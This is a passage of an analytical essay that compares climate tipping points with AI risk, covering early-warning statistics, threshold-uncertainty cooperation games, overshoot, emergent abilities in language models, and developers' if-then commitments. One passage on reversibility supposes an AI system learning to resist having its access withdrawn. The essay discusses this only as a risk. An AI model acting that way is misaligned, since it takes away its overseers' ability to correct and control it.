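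More than 2,200 papers now use the term "tipping point". Kopp's team finds it applied to the collapse of ocean currents, social breakdown such as conflict and mass migration, welcome changes such as the spread of electric cars, and the moment when the sea rises too high for a sea wall. The sea wall case can be explained without feedback. The physical cases also differ from one another, most obviously in speed.

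Their most serious objection is that there may be no single tipping "point". In some climate models, the AMOC collapses in one run and survives in another, although greenhouse gases follow exactly the same path in both. These runs suggest that the AMOC may have no fixed threshold, so the wide published range may not just reflect ignorance of one. Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points* reports that, for similar reasons, the climate researcher Lohmann and many others prefer to speak of "critical ranges".

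Kopp and colleagues also think the term misleads policymakers and the public. Governments negotiated the 1.5°C limit to reduce harm, but many people speak of "the 1.5°C tipping point", and interviews and surveys suggest that participants in the 2017 climate negotiations often confused the limit with a tipping point. If the world passes 1.5°C and nothing dramatic happens, scientists may lose credibility. People who expect catastrophe just beyond the limit may give up, or support risky emergency measures such as spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Slow collapses are also hard to rally people around. Kopp told Grist, an environmental news site, that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing.

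The evidence for these effects on the public is thin, and Kopp's team presents several of them as hypotheses to test. In one experiment, people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual climate change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. This is some evidence against both the claim that the term paralyses people and the claim that it moves them to act. The objections to the concept itself are stronger, and they matter more for AI.

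### How tipping-point researchers answered

Lenton replied in an email to Grist that tipping points are real and well established in both climate and social systems, and that readers of the paper might wrongly conclude that they don't exist. He also said the paper misrepresented his and his colleagues' work to clarify the term. But *Reflecting on the Science of Climate Tipping Points* (Stocker, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes a "diverging perception" of the subject among scientists and the public.

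Armstrong McKay conceded more, telling McKenzie that people sometimes present tipping points as far more definite than they are. Even Greenland's threshold, one of the better known, could lie anywhere from 0.8°C to 3°C of warming. He would still keep the term because it conveys that some changes lock themselves in.

Both men later helped write *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious attempt to repair the concept. The paper reserves the term "tipping point" for changes with three properties: a feedback strong enough to sustain itself, a threshold at which a small change in conditions has a large effect, and persistence. It uses "persistence" rather than "irreversibility" because people can often undo a shift that would not undo itself, as when engineers restart a collapsed power grid. The spread of smartphones does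 not qualify because it had feedbacks and lock-in but no sharp threshold.

One reply to the complaint that thresholds are given as single numbers is that a threshold usually depends on several conditions at once. The Amazon might survive 50 per cent deforestation in one climate but collapse after 20 per cent in a hotter or drier one, so a level of deforestation that is safe today may not be safe later. A threshold for AI would presumably move too. An amount of computing power that produced no jump in capability with one training method might produce one with a better method.

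The repair leaves two gaps. Abrams and colleagues say electric-car adoption shows threshold behaviour because its curve is S-shaped, but ordinary growth towards a ceiling also produces an S-shaped curve without any threshold, and smartphone adoption followed a similar curve. A surface also does not explain how two runs with identical greenhouse gases can lead to different outcomes, because both runs are at the same point on the chart.

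Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, have a better answer to that problem. They locate the relevant boundary among the states of the system, as the unstable state does in the fold, so chance fluctuations can carry one run across it and not another. The drawback is that observers rarely know where this boundary lies and can't simply read it off a record. Börner and Dijkstra therefore define a tipping event by what a record does show. They first fit a model in which the system responds in proportion to its driver:

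m dx/dt = −(x − x*) + βF(t)

F is the driver, β is the system's sensitivity to it, x* is the resting state when F is zero, and m is the time the system takes to respond. The system has tipped if the model fits before the change, the model keeps failing afterwards unless the analyst changes x*, and a known feedback explains the departure.

They tried the test on simulations of the AMOC, using a version of the model that can oscillate. It roughly reproduced the circulation's weakening and recovery under moderate emissions. Under high emissions, the circulation ended up more than 5 Sv weaker than the model predicted, which indicated a tipping event. But the test's result depends on choosing the right model. In a second set of runs, a version that oscillated over decades misclassified cases that a version with centuries-long oscillations classified correctly.

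This test could help settle whether a past change in AI was a tipping event, if researchers had a good record of both the driver and the response. It works only after the new regime has lasted for a while, so it cannot serve as a warning. Börner and Dijkstra also leave its use on adaptive systems, including social and technical ones, to future work.

### What the mathematics needs

The early-warning statistics ask for more than a clear definition. Critical slowing down follows from the fold equation only under four conditions:

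- Something pulls the system back towards a resting state after a disturbance.
- The control parameter changes much more slowly than the system recovers.
- Disturbances are small compared with the distance to the edge of the safe region.
- Observers measure the same variable in the same way throughout.

Even in the climate, the driver of change isn't always slow. In one set of simulations that Börner and Dijkstra analysed, all starting from the same state, the AMOC survived when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year and collapsed when it rose by 2.5.

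Researchers have ignored such conditions before. In the 1970s, enthusiasts applied catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that Kasirzadeh thinks fits AI risk well, to economics, psychology and linguistics. Critics objected that its narrow assumptions did not match these systems and that its predictions were hard to test, and the theory fell out of favour. Börner and Dijkstra warn that the same could happen to tipping theory.

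### No resting state at the AI frontier

The most capable AI systems keep improving, so it is hard to say what state they would return to after a disturbance. An upward trend doesn't rule out a resting state, because that state can move. The share of views going to electric cars in Britain was also rising, but it still fell back after each spike. The comparison depends on whether anything pulls AI capability back to its path in the same way.

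Suppose, purely as an illustration, that capability doubles every year and a chip shortage costs developers six months. If they then carry on at the old pace, capability stays at about 71 per cent of its old trend indefinitely. In symbols, let c be the logarithm of capability and r its steady rate of growth:

dc/dt = r

A displacement ε from the trend then obeys dε/dt = 0, so it never shrinks. The recovery rate is zero, the lag-1 autocorrelation is one, and random shocks make the variance grow for as long as the series lasts. In the fold, the recovery rate reaches zero only at the threshold. This series has no threshold, but its statistics would look like a warning of one throughout.

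Subtracting a smoothed trend, as Boulton's team did, would not solve the problem. The subtraction forces the remaining data to hover around zero, so the measured recovery rate would depend mostly on how heavily the analyst had smoothed the data. The problem is worse if AI progress speeds up further progress, because a head start then grows over time instead of fading.

Competition might supply some of the missing pull toward equilibrium, since a developer that falls behind can copy the leaders and catch up. That would give the gap between developers a level it tends to return to, but it would not do so for the frontier, because the leader has nobody to copy.

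This argument applies most strongly to capability jumps and self-sustaining acceleration. It is weaker for loss of control, because people's ability to intervene could stay level for years, dip after an incident and recover.

### Fast drivers, large shocks and changing tests

The requirement of a slow driver also looks hard to meet. Developers usually increase the scale of training when they build a new model, so the control parameter and the capability change in the same step, and no one can watch the capability settle while the control parameter slowly increases. The feedback gain has the same problem, since it changes as AI improves.

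Fast drivers can also create false evidence of a tipping point. Börner and Dijkstra note that even a system that responds in simple proportion can appear to show hysteresis if it responds slowly. Their equation shows this when x* is 0, β and m are both 1, and F rises by one unit a year to 10 and then falls at the same rate. When F passes 5, x is about 4 on the way up and about 6 on the way down. The two paths form a loop, although the system has only one resting state for each value of F. Laws and institutions that adjust slowly to AI could produce the same loop, and a researcher might mistake the delay for lock-in.

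AI development also has few small, constant disturbances like the weather over the Atlantic. The frontier depends on a few developers, and a single new training method or an export ban on advanced chips can shift it more in one step than the variance formula allows.

Early-warning signals would be hard to measure in AI even if there were more public data on frontier models. Developers and researchers replace tests when models begin to answer nearly everything correctly, which interrupts the time series. Even an unchanged test can mislead, because the variance of a model's score depends on its accuracy. If a model has the same chance of getting each of 100 independent questions right, its score varies by luck with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points when that chance is 5 per cent, and 5 points when it is 50 per cent. The variance therefore rises more than fivefold as the model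 improves, which an analyst could mistake for an early warning of an abrupt transition.

People also react to forecasts. Abrams and colleagues rate threshold behaviour as weakest in social systems because these, unlike physical systems, can anticipate a threshold and work to avoid it or bring it about. A climate warning can change how much carbon dioxide people emit, but it doesn't change how seawater responds to salt. A credible warning that AI research was about to accelerate itself might lead one government to restrict the research and a rival developer to speed it up. Either response could alter the feedback described in the warning, and earlier data would be of little use for predicting what came next.

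### "Phase transition" as a figure of speech

Researchers who study neural networks have a similar dispute. They often call a sudden change in a network a phase transition, the physicists' term for changes such as water turning to ice. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, recount a caution from a review by Bahri and colleagues. The classical theory of phase transitions describes matter in equilibrium, whose large-scale properties have settled, whereas a network keeps changing during training. On this view, the term as used in deep learning is a metaphor for a change in how training behaves.

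Hong and Hong are more willing to take the phrase literally. They trained a small language model, with 3.6 million parameters, to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, several measures of its vocabulary shifted together as random fragments gave way to real words, although the usual error curves showed no sign of the change. The agreement between measures suggests that something in the model reorganised. It doesn't show that the model had two stable states, or that it would resist going back. Their experiment tracked changes over training time, which can't be held fixed while the network settles, whereas a physicist can hold water at a fixed temperature.

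Other work comes closer to the literal meaning. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, begins to solve new examples of the same problem. Hong and Hong describe a model of this by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, in which memorising and generalising are two competing states of a small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). The balance between the states shifts with the strength of regularisation, a setting that discourages needless complexity, and the model shows hysteresis. The experimenter controls the regularisation and can define both states. This is good evidence that a neural network can have a real transition of this kind, but modular addition is a far narrower problem than those across the whole AI frontier.

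### Parts of AI that do have a baseline

The best reply to the sceptics, drawn from the grokking model, is that the conditions can fail for AI as a whole and still hold for some part of it. Oceanographers likewise apply the fold equation to one current, with a measured strength and a known feedback, rather than to the whole climate.

A single training run is one candidate, because researchers can keep the test and the data fixed, repeat the run many times, and slowly change only one setting. But most quantities drift as the network learns, so the statistics would make sense only on a plateau, or for a network that had settled before the researchers began to change the setting.

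An oversight process may suit the method better, because its normal workload gives it a baseline. For example, a team that can review 100 flagged AI actions a day might have a backlog of 200 after a bad week. With 80 new flags a day, the team clears the backlog in 10 days. With 95 it needs 40 days, and with 99 it needs 200. Recovery slows as the workload nears capacity, and the team could measure this without a theory of what AI systems will be able to do next year.

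Even this made-up case may not continue to meet the method's conditions. A new rule for flagging actions would make the data from before and after the change hard to compare. If the number of flags grows every month, a 200-day recovery is no longer fast compared with that growth, so the method becomes least reliable when the team most needs it. An overloaded team also hasn't necessarily reached a tipping point, since it will catch up if the flags fall back to 80 a day. It would have reached one if the overload caused further overload, for example if hurried reviewers missed faults that then produced more flags than the team could clear.

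## The case for borrowing the decision rules and leaving the statistics

Even if nobody can measure critical slowing down at the AI frontier, developers and governments still have to decide how fast to move and when to stop. Climate negotiators have a similar problem, because they have to agree on emissions without knowing where the thresholds lie. A third position on the comparison is that AI policy should borrow what researchers have learned about such decisions, but not the early-warning statistics. The evidence comes from laboratory games and climate models, so how well each lesson applies to AI depends on how closely AI development resembles them.

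### Games with a hidden threshold

A threshold can make cooperation easier if everyone knows where it is. A country that emits more than its share normally keeps the gain and spreads the harm over the whole world. If the extra emissions would set off a catastrophe, the country would also bring disaster on itself, so it has a reason to keep to an agreed limit. Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes nature as the enforcer of such an agreement.

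Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether this still works when the threshold is uncertain. They had 400 students play for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member 5 cents, whoever had bought it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

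In one version the threshold was 150 chips. If players contributed equally, each would give 15 chips and go home with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold, and the other two failed because one member in each gave far less than promised. When the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

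For ten other groups, the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked it only after the players had paid. These groups collected 77 chips on average, about half as many as the groups with a known threshold. Nine of them had no chance of escaping the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance but did not escape it. Their players proposed higher targets than players who knew the threshold, but 82 per cent then gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2 per cent of those who knew it.

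The chips stood for cuts in emissions, but the experimenters didn't tell the students this. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that the results therefore apply to other dangerous thresholds that people can avoid only by acting together, and they mention space debris, overfishing and antibiotic resistance. AI development could be another case.

### Why nobody gives

A simplified game, made up for illustration, shows what goes wrong. Ten players can each contribute up to 10 units, losing 1 point per unit, and each loses another 15 points if the total falls short of the threshold. If the threshold is known to be 100, the group reaches it only if everyone contributes all 10 units. A player who withholds all 10 saves 10 points but loses 15, so each player does better by contributing as long as the others do.

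Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The group never needs more than 100 and will probably need less, but each unit now reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.15 to the player who gives the unit and 1.5 to the ten players together. Since a unit costs 1, no player gains by giving, whatever the others do. They all give nothing and lose 15 each, although each would have lost only 10 if all had given everything.

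Cooperation becomes possible again if the range is narrow enough. If the players know that the threshold lies between 85 and 100, a unit withheld from a full total costs its owner 15/15, or 1, which just cancels the saving. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping*, give a general formula for the widest range at which players still have a reason to cooperate:

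φ = X/(c − b)

X is the loss to each player, c is the cost of the most expensive unit, and b is what a unit returns to its giver regardless of the threshold. In the poker-chip game, φ is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. The 2014 experiment tested this prediction with five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
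|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When the range was ten chips wider, every group failed. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions and shouldn't count as a replication.

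In the formula, giving depends on the size of the loss as well as on uncertainty. If the loss in the simplified game were 150 instead of 15, each unit would save its giver 1.5, and everyone would give even with the threshold anywhere from 0 to 100. AI developers might likewise hold back out of self-interest if they believed a catastrophe could kill everybody, but each acts on its own estimate of the loss. A developer has less reason to hold back if it thinks the danger is slight (a small X) or the reward for being first is enormous (a large c). AI developers disagree about the odds, which the 2012 students agreed on despite being uncertain about the loss.

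Caution isn't always best for the group either. In the simplified game, the players can raise at most 100 units between them. If the threshold lay between 50 and 150, raising all 100 would give them an even chance of success. Each would pay 10 and still face an expected loss of 7.5, a total of 17.5, while giving nothing would cost each player 15. Acting on the cautious end of the range makes sense only if the group can reach it, or can at least reduce the risk by enough to justify the cost.

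### How precise a warning would have to be

An early-warning signal might restore cooperation by narrowing the range of possible thresholds. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with 40 Australian dollars and could pay up to $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account fell short of the threshold, players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 or to $108–132.

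To compare the groups fairly, Hurlstone's team asked how many had collected at least $120. Nine of the ten groups did when they knew the threshold, but only three of ten did when they were uncertain throughout. Four did with the wide warning and seven with the narrow one. With so few groups, even the difference between three and seven could be due to chance, although the narrow warning clearly increased what people gave in the second half.

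Even if the statistics work, these results are a reason to leave them behind. If developers learned from a signal only that some transition was becoming more likely, it would at best resemble the wide warning. Barrett and Dannenberg add that climate warnings tend to arrive late, when few options for prevention remain. For AI, nobody can even state the odds of a threshold lying in a given place. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation suffered most when players did not know the probability distribution. It also reports that cooperation improved when players signaled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

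### What the games leave out

One can apply the games to AI by treating restraint as the contribution. A developer contributes, for example, by delaying a model or by using computing power for safety tests instead of new products. It bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. The games suggest that developers would show too little restraint even if they all wanted to avoid the catastrophe, and that voluntary promises would do little to change this.

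The comparison is weakest in its assumption that contributions add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so one country can make up for another's shortfall. If a single AI model could cause a catastrophe, however, the least careful developer might matter more than the average one. Restraint could even do harm if it handed the lead to a less careful rival, which cannot happen when the contributions are poker chips.

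The players also knew that a threshold existed and that missing it would cost them money, whereas developers disagree about whether there is a threshold. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so persuading developers that a threshold exists might help a little. The players were also students playing for a few euros, with no shareholders, governments or military rivals to consider.

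### Passing a threshold and coming back

A brief overshoot need not tip a system, and Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, worked out how long it can safely last. For an overshoot that rises and falls symmetrically, the system does not tip if

χ < 16τ²/t²

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at the level where warming settles. The height of the overshoot, χ, is the peak excess over the threshold divided by the distance between the threshold and that final level. If τ is 50 years, for example, an overshoot with χ = 1 is safe for up to 200 years, and one with χ = 1/4 is safe for up to 400. Halving the time above the threshold allows a peak four times as high.

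A higher temperature peak can do less damage than a lower one if warming falls back sooner. In a simple model of the AMOC with a threshold at 4°C of warming, a peak of 5°C caused a collapse when warming took about 3,500 years to settle back to 1.5°C. A peak of 6°C did no lasting damage when the return took 1,150 years. Ritchie's team also compared an ice cap, which responds slowly and has a low threshold, with the Amazon, which responds quickly and has a higher one. A peak of 3.5°C with a 350-year return destroyed only the ice cap, while a peak of 5°C with a 120-year return destroyed only the forest.

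These models are deliberately simple and treat each system separately, although one collapse might help cause another. They also assume people could cool the planet within a century or so, which Ritchie and colleagues say may not be possible with available technology. Peter Cox, one of the team, told Mongabay (*Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects*, 2021) that the results show there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change. Lade, a researcher outside the team, worried that people would take the results as permission to do nothing for a century.

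For AI, overshoot suggests that a developer's ability to go back quickly matters more than whether it ever goes too far. A company can correct an overshoot in autonomy by withdrawing an AI system's access to email, money or computer networks within hours. But it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or take back a training method that rivals have learned. This is an argument for releasing systems in stages and keeping each step reversible, especially the steps whose effects would spread fastest.

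The numerical rule carries over to AI less well. It requires the location of the threshold and the recovery time τ, which Ritchie and colleagues say researchers can estimate from lag-1 autocorrelation. Calculating a safe overshoot time for AI would therefore require the statistics that this position excludes. An AI overshoot could also remove the means of reversing it, for instance if a system learned to resist having its access withdrawn, whereas the planet's temperature does not resist being lowered in that sense.

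### How fast instead of how far

The AMOC may be more sensitive to the speed of warming than to its level, according to *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026). The paper's three simulations in the Community Earth System Model each raised carbon dioxide to about four times its pre-industrial level. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the increase took 1,750 years, and the circulation remained strong at 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 and 5 parts per million a year, the circulation began to collapse at about 2°C. The actual concentration has recently risen by about 2.6 parts per million a year.

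In the slow run, the surface and the deeper ocean became lighter at the same pace, so sinking continued. More evaporation also made the Atlantic saltier, and retreating sea ice let the ocean lose more heat to the air. In the fast runs, the surface became lighter well before the deeper ocean, and the sinking stopped. Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* quotes Dijkstra as saying that under faster warming "the ocean simply can't keep up". This is rate-induced tipping, in which a system fails to follow a state that is still stable.

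The result comes from one model and a sensitive starting point. To correct for the model's excessive stability, van Westen and colleagues added a constant 0.45 Sv of fresh water, so the 2°C figure is not a forecast for the real ocean. They also don't claim that the collapse would be permanent. The article's *Peer Review File (2026)* shows that a referee of the first version doubted whether speed was the cause, since the slow run was compared only with emission scenarios that also differed in size and mix of pollutants. The two faster runs resolve most of that objection. Another referee, Anastasia Romanou, preferred to say that a threshold exists but depends on the rate.

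The researchers also used a five-box model of the Atlantic, which is more useful for the comparison with AI. In its basic form, with the same large supply of fresh water, 5°C of atmospheric warming over the North Atlantic caused a collapse no matter how slowly the warming came. The team then let the supply of fresh water decline as the ocean warmed, as it did in the full climate model. The circulation survived warming of 0.01°C a year but collapsed at 0.05°C a year. Slower warming helped only because it gave the fresh water time to decline, which stabilised the circulation.

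Slowing AI development would help in the same way if people used the time to improve their oversight. Suppose that AI progress adds 12 units of oversight work a year while people's capacity to do it grows by 10. The shortfall widens by 2 units a year. Slowing AI progress until it added only 10 units a year would stop the shortfall from growing, however capable AI eventually became. A one-year pause would reduce the shortfall by 10 units, which would take five years to grow back at the old pace.

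Both benefits disappear if oversight stops improving when AI does. Researchers may need access to more advanced systems to learn how to supervise them, so a pause might also slow progress on oversight. If no form of oversight works above some level of capability, a slower pace only delays the problem, as in the basic box model. Delay could do harm if the main danger is gradual dependence on AI, because people would have longer to lose the skills needed to manage without it. The AMOC result therefore supports a slower pace only together with evidence that people are using the extra time.

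### Named thresholds and who enforces them

AI developers have already adopted if-then commitments, which let them act without knowing where a tipping point lies. A developer promises to take specified precautions before going further if a model shows a specified capability. For example, it might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until tests show that the model's safeguards work. The developer needs a test for the capability, but it doesn't need a theory of when AI as a whole might tip.

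Critics can object that such a threshold is arbitrary. The chosen test score may not mark any change in risk, and the danger may begin well before it or depend on how people use the model. Climate policy has the same weakness. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord presented 2°C as the scientific view of where danger begins, but Hurlstone and colleagues point out that no such view existed, and within a year negotiators were discussing 1.5°C.

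An arbitrary line can still be useful, as speed limits are. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and others in which requiring groups to also meet a target halfway through the game modestly improved their chances of reaching the final threshold. But the final threshold was known, and the experimenters enforced it. A company that passes its own capability threshold suffers no automatic loss, so Barrett's argument that nature enforces the agreement doesn't apply, and someone else has to penalize companies for crossing the line.

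Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how weak an unenforced promise can be. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it replaced the policy containing that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect this from the threshold games, since a pause hurts a company most when its rivals are close behind. One company's decision can't confirm the theory, though, and a promise that depends on what rivals do may be more believable than an unconditional one.

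The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels for loss of control use a scale of evidence instead of a single threshold. They are based on an intelligence method called indications and warning, in which analysts first list indicators (behaviours that would in theory point to a loss of control) and then look for indications (documented cases of those behaviours). The institute also argues that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome should make the risk a security priority.

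The institute reports that all seven of its indicators have appeared, and some of the evidence comes from real use, which is beyond the research-only Level 1. The proposal avoids the false precision of a single threshold, but it has two weaknesses as a decision rule. Level 4 includes measurable harm, which is late for a warning if the change is fast. The institute also leaves specific countermeasures to later publications, so the levels are not yet tied to specific actions.

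Calls to slow the development of the most capable models are closer to the lesson of the AMOC simulations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), published after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate worldwide. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic had committed to the first step on its own and that OpenAI had promised to match it. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

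Outside evaluators could show whether a company keeps its promises, but they wouldn't make keeping those promises profitable. The students in the uncertain games broke their pledges because they had no financial incentive to give. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives by treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so joining benefited a country as long as enough others joined. An agreement on AI could similarly reserve advanced chips for developers that accept inspection. This rule would not require anyone to locate a tipping point, but it would work only if the countries that make the chips agreed to it and developers could not easily get them elsewhere.

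## Whether AI capabilities jump at a threshold

A capability jump should be the easiest of the three AI transitions to observe, because developers test every new model. But a steep rise in test scores can have several causes. Suppose we could measure the ability of successive models on an ideal scale. If the values are 10, 11, 12, 20, 21, ability itself jumps between the third and fourth models. If they are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and the test scores any ability below 13 as zero, the score jumps even though the models improved evenly. If they are 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, the growth rate has doubled without a jump in ability. Nobody has such a scale, so since 2022 researchers have argued about which of these patterns their charts show.

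### The 2022 claim of emergent abilities

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average prediction error falls along a smooth curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that scores on particular tasks often did not follow such a curve. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On the paper's charts, the score stays near random guessing over a wide range of computing power, then climbs well above it. The paper described this as a phase transition.

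On a set of simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³, five times as many. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the design was at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a broadly similar design and about eight times the computing power. The difference between GPT-3 and LaMDA suggests that computing power alone is a poor control parameter. Wei's team said that better training data could make an ability appear with less computing power.

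Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that a test that accepts only a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, small models were already assigning increasing probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. The researchers thought strict scoring was at best part of the explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on multiple-choice questions, where an answer can't be partly right.

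### The 2023 reply

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created many of these jumps by their choice of score. They assumed that the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly with a model's size. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer's team admitted is untrue. Its curves nevertheless resembled the published jumps.

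They then rescored the answers that GPT-3 models gave to multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Only four models were available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a smooth curve could easily look like a step.

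Schaeffer's team also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice grade. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used a score that also counts the probability the model gave to the right option. This weakens the 2022 argument from such tasks. The team also created jumps in image-recognition networks, for instance by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

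A smooth score is not necessarily a better one, though. If the right answer to a sum is 21, a count of wrong digits treats 22 and 11 as equally bad, even though 22 is much closer. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) use this example in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* to argue that a score which ignores the structure of a task may not measure progress towards learning it. Schaeffer and colleagues said only that some claimed jumps were mirages, and did not rule out real ones.

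### Fifty steps that must all succeed

The effect of all-or-nothing scoring grows with the length of the task. An example is a task of 50 steps that must all succeed, assuming that each step succeeds or fails independently.

| Success rate per step | Average failures in 50 steps | Chance of completing 5 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 77.4% | 7.7% |
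| 98% | 1 | 90.4% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 99.5% | 95.1% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 99 per cent lifts the score on the whole task from 0.5 to 60.5 per cent, though nothing in the system changes abruptly. A researcher who tracked the rate per step could have forecast the rise. One who ran the whole task 100 times when the rate per step was 90 per cent would have had about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes.

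Such a jump can still matter, because success in the real world is often all-or-nothing too. Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as an intrusion into a well-defended computer network, require every step in a long chain to succeed. The relevant number for defenders is the chance that the whole chain works, and it has risen more than a hundredfold. The sea wall that Kopp's team discussed is a similar case.

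Real tasks differ from the formula in ways that can move the jump. Attackers can try repeatedly, and at 0.5 per cent per attempt, 200 independent attempts give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. If attempts are easy to repeat and failures go unnoticed, the system becomes dangerous long before its score looks alarming. An AI system may also be able to check its own work. If it notices every failed step and gets one more independent try, its success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 per cent. A change in the software around the model could therefore cause the whole jump, with no new training.

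### Jumps that survive a change of score

Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the 2023 paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Part of the dispute is over what "emergent" means. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some studies call an ability emergent because developers did not train the model for it, even if it appeared gradually. Others attribute the apparent jumps to larger models being predictably better at using examples in a prompt.

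Some jumps remain when researchers use continuous scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appear once a model's average prediction error falls below a particular level, whichever kind of score they used. On this account, the control parameter is the model's prediction error rather than its size. That might explain why GPT-3 and LaMDA needed different amounts of computing power, but it doesn't explain why an ability appears at one level of error rather than another.

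Jumps may also be due to chance. Training starts from random settings, determined by a number called the seed, so two models of the same size can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that on some tasks the results fall into two clusters. Some seeds produce a model that has learned the task and others don't, and the odds of success rise gradually with model size.

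Suppose that models score 90 per cent if they learn a task and 10 per cent if they don't, and that the chance of learning it is 20, 40 and 60 per cent at three successive sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 26 to 42 to 58 per cent. A laboratory that trained only one model of each size might record scores of 10, 10 and 90 per cent, and report a threshold at the third size. The clusters remained when Zhao's team used continuous scores, so all-or-nothing grading did not cause them.

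This resembles the climate models in which the AMOC collapses in one run and survives in another under the same greenhouse gases. A threshold may still exist, but in a different place from where it appears on the chart. Zhao and colleagues found that the split into two clusters can appear abruptly at a certain model size, well below the size at which most seeds succeed. Several small models might therefore give an earlier indication than one large one, although repeated training would be very expensive at the frontier.

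*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this result to changes during training. It examines Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly in individual models, when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for the task, but this happened at random times rather than after a fixed amount of training.

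This makes forecasting difficult even if the average is smooth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that testing a partly trained model gives only limited assurance about the finished one. It also notes that an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. If researchers could identify that mechanism in advance, they would have something better to track than the final score.

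### The percolation model

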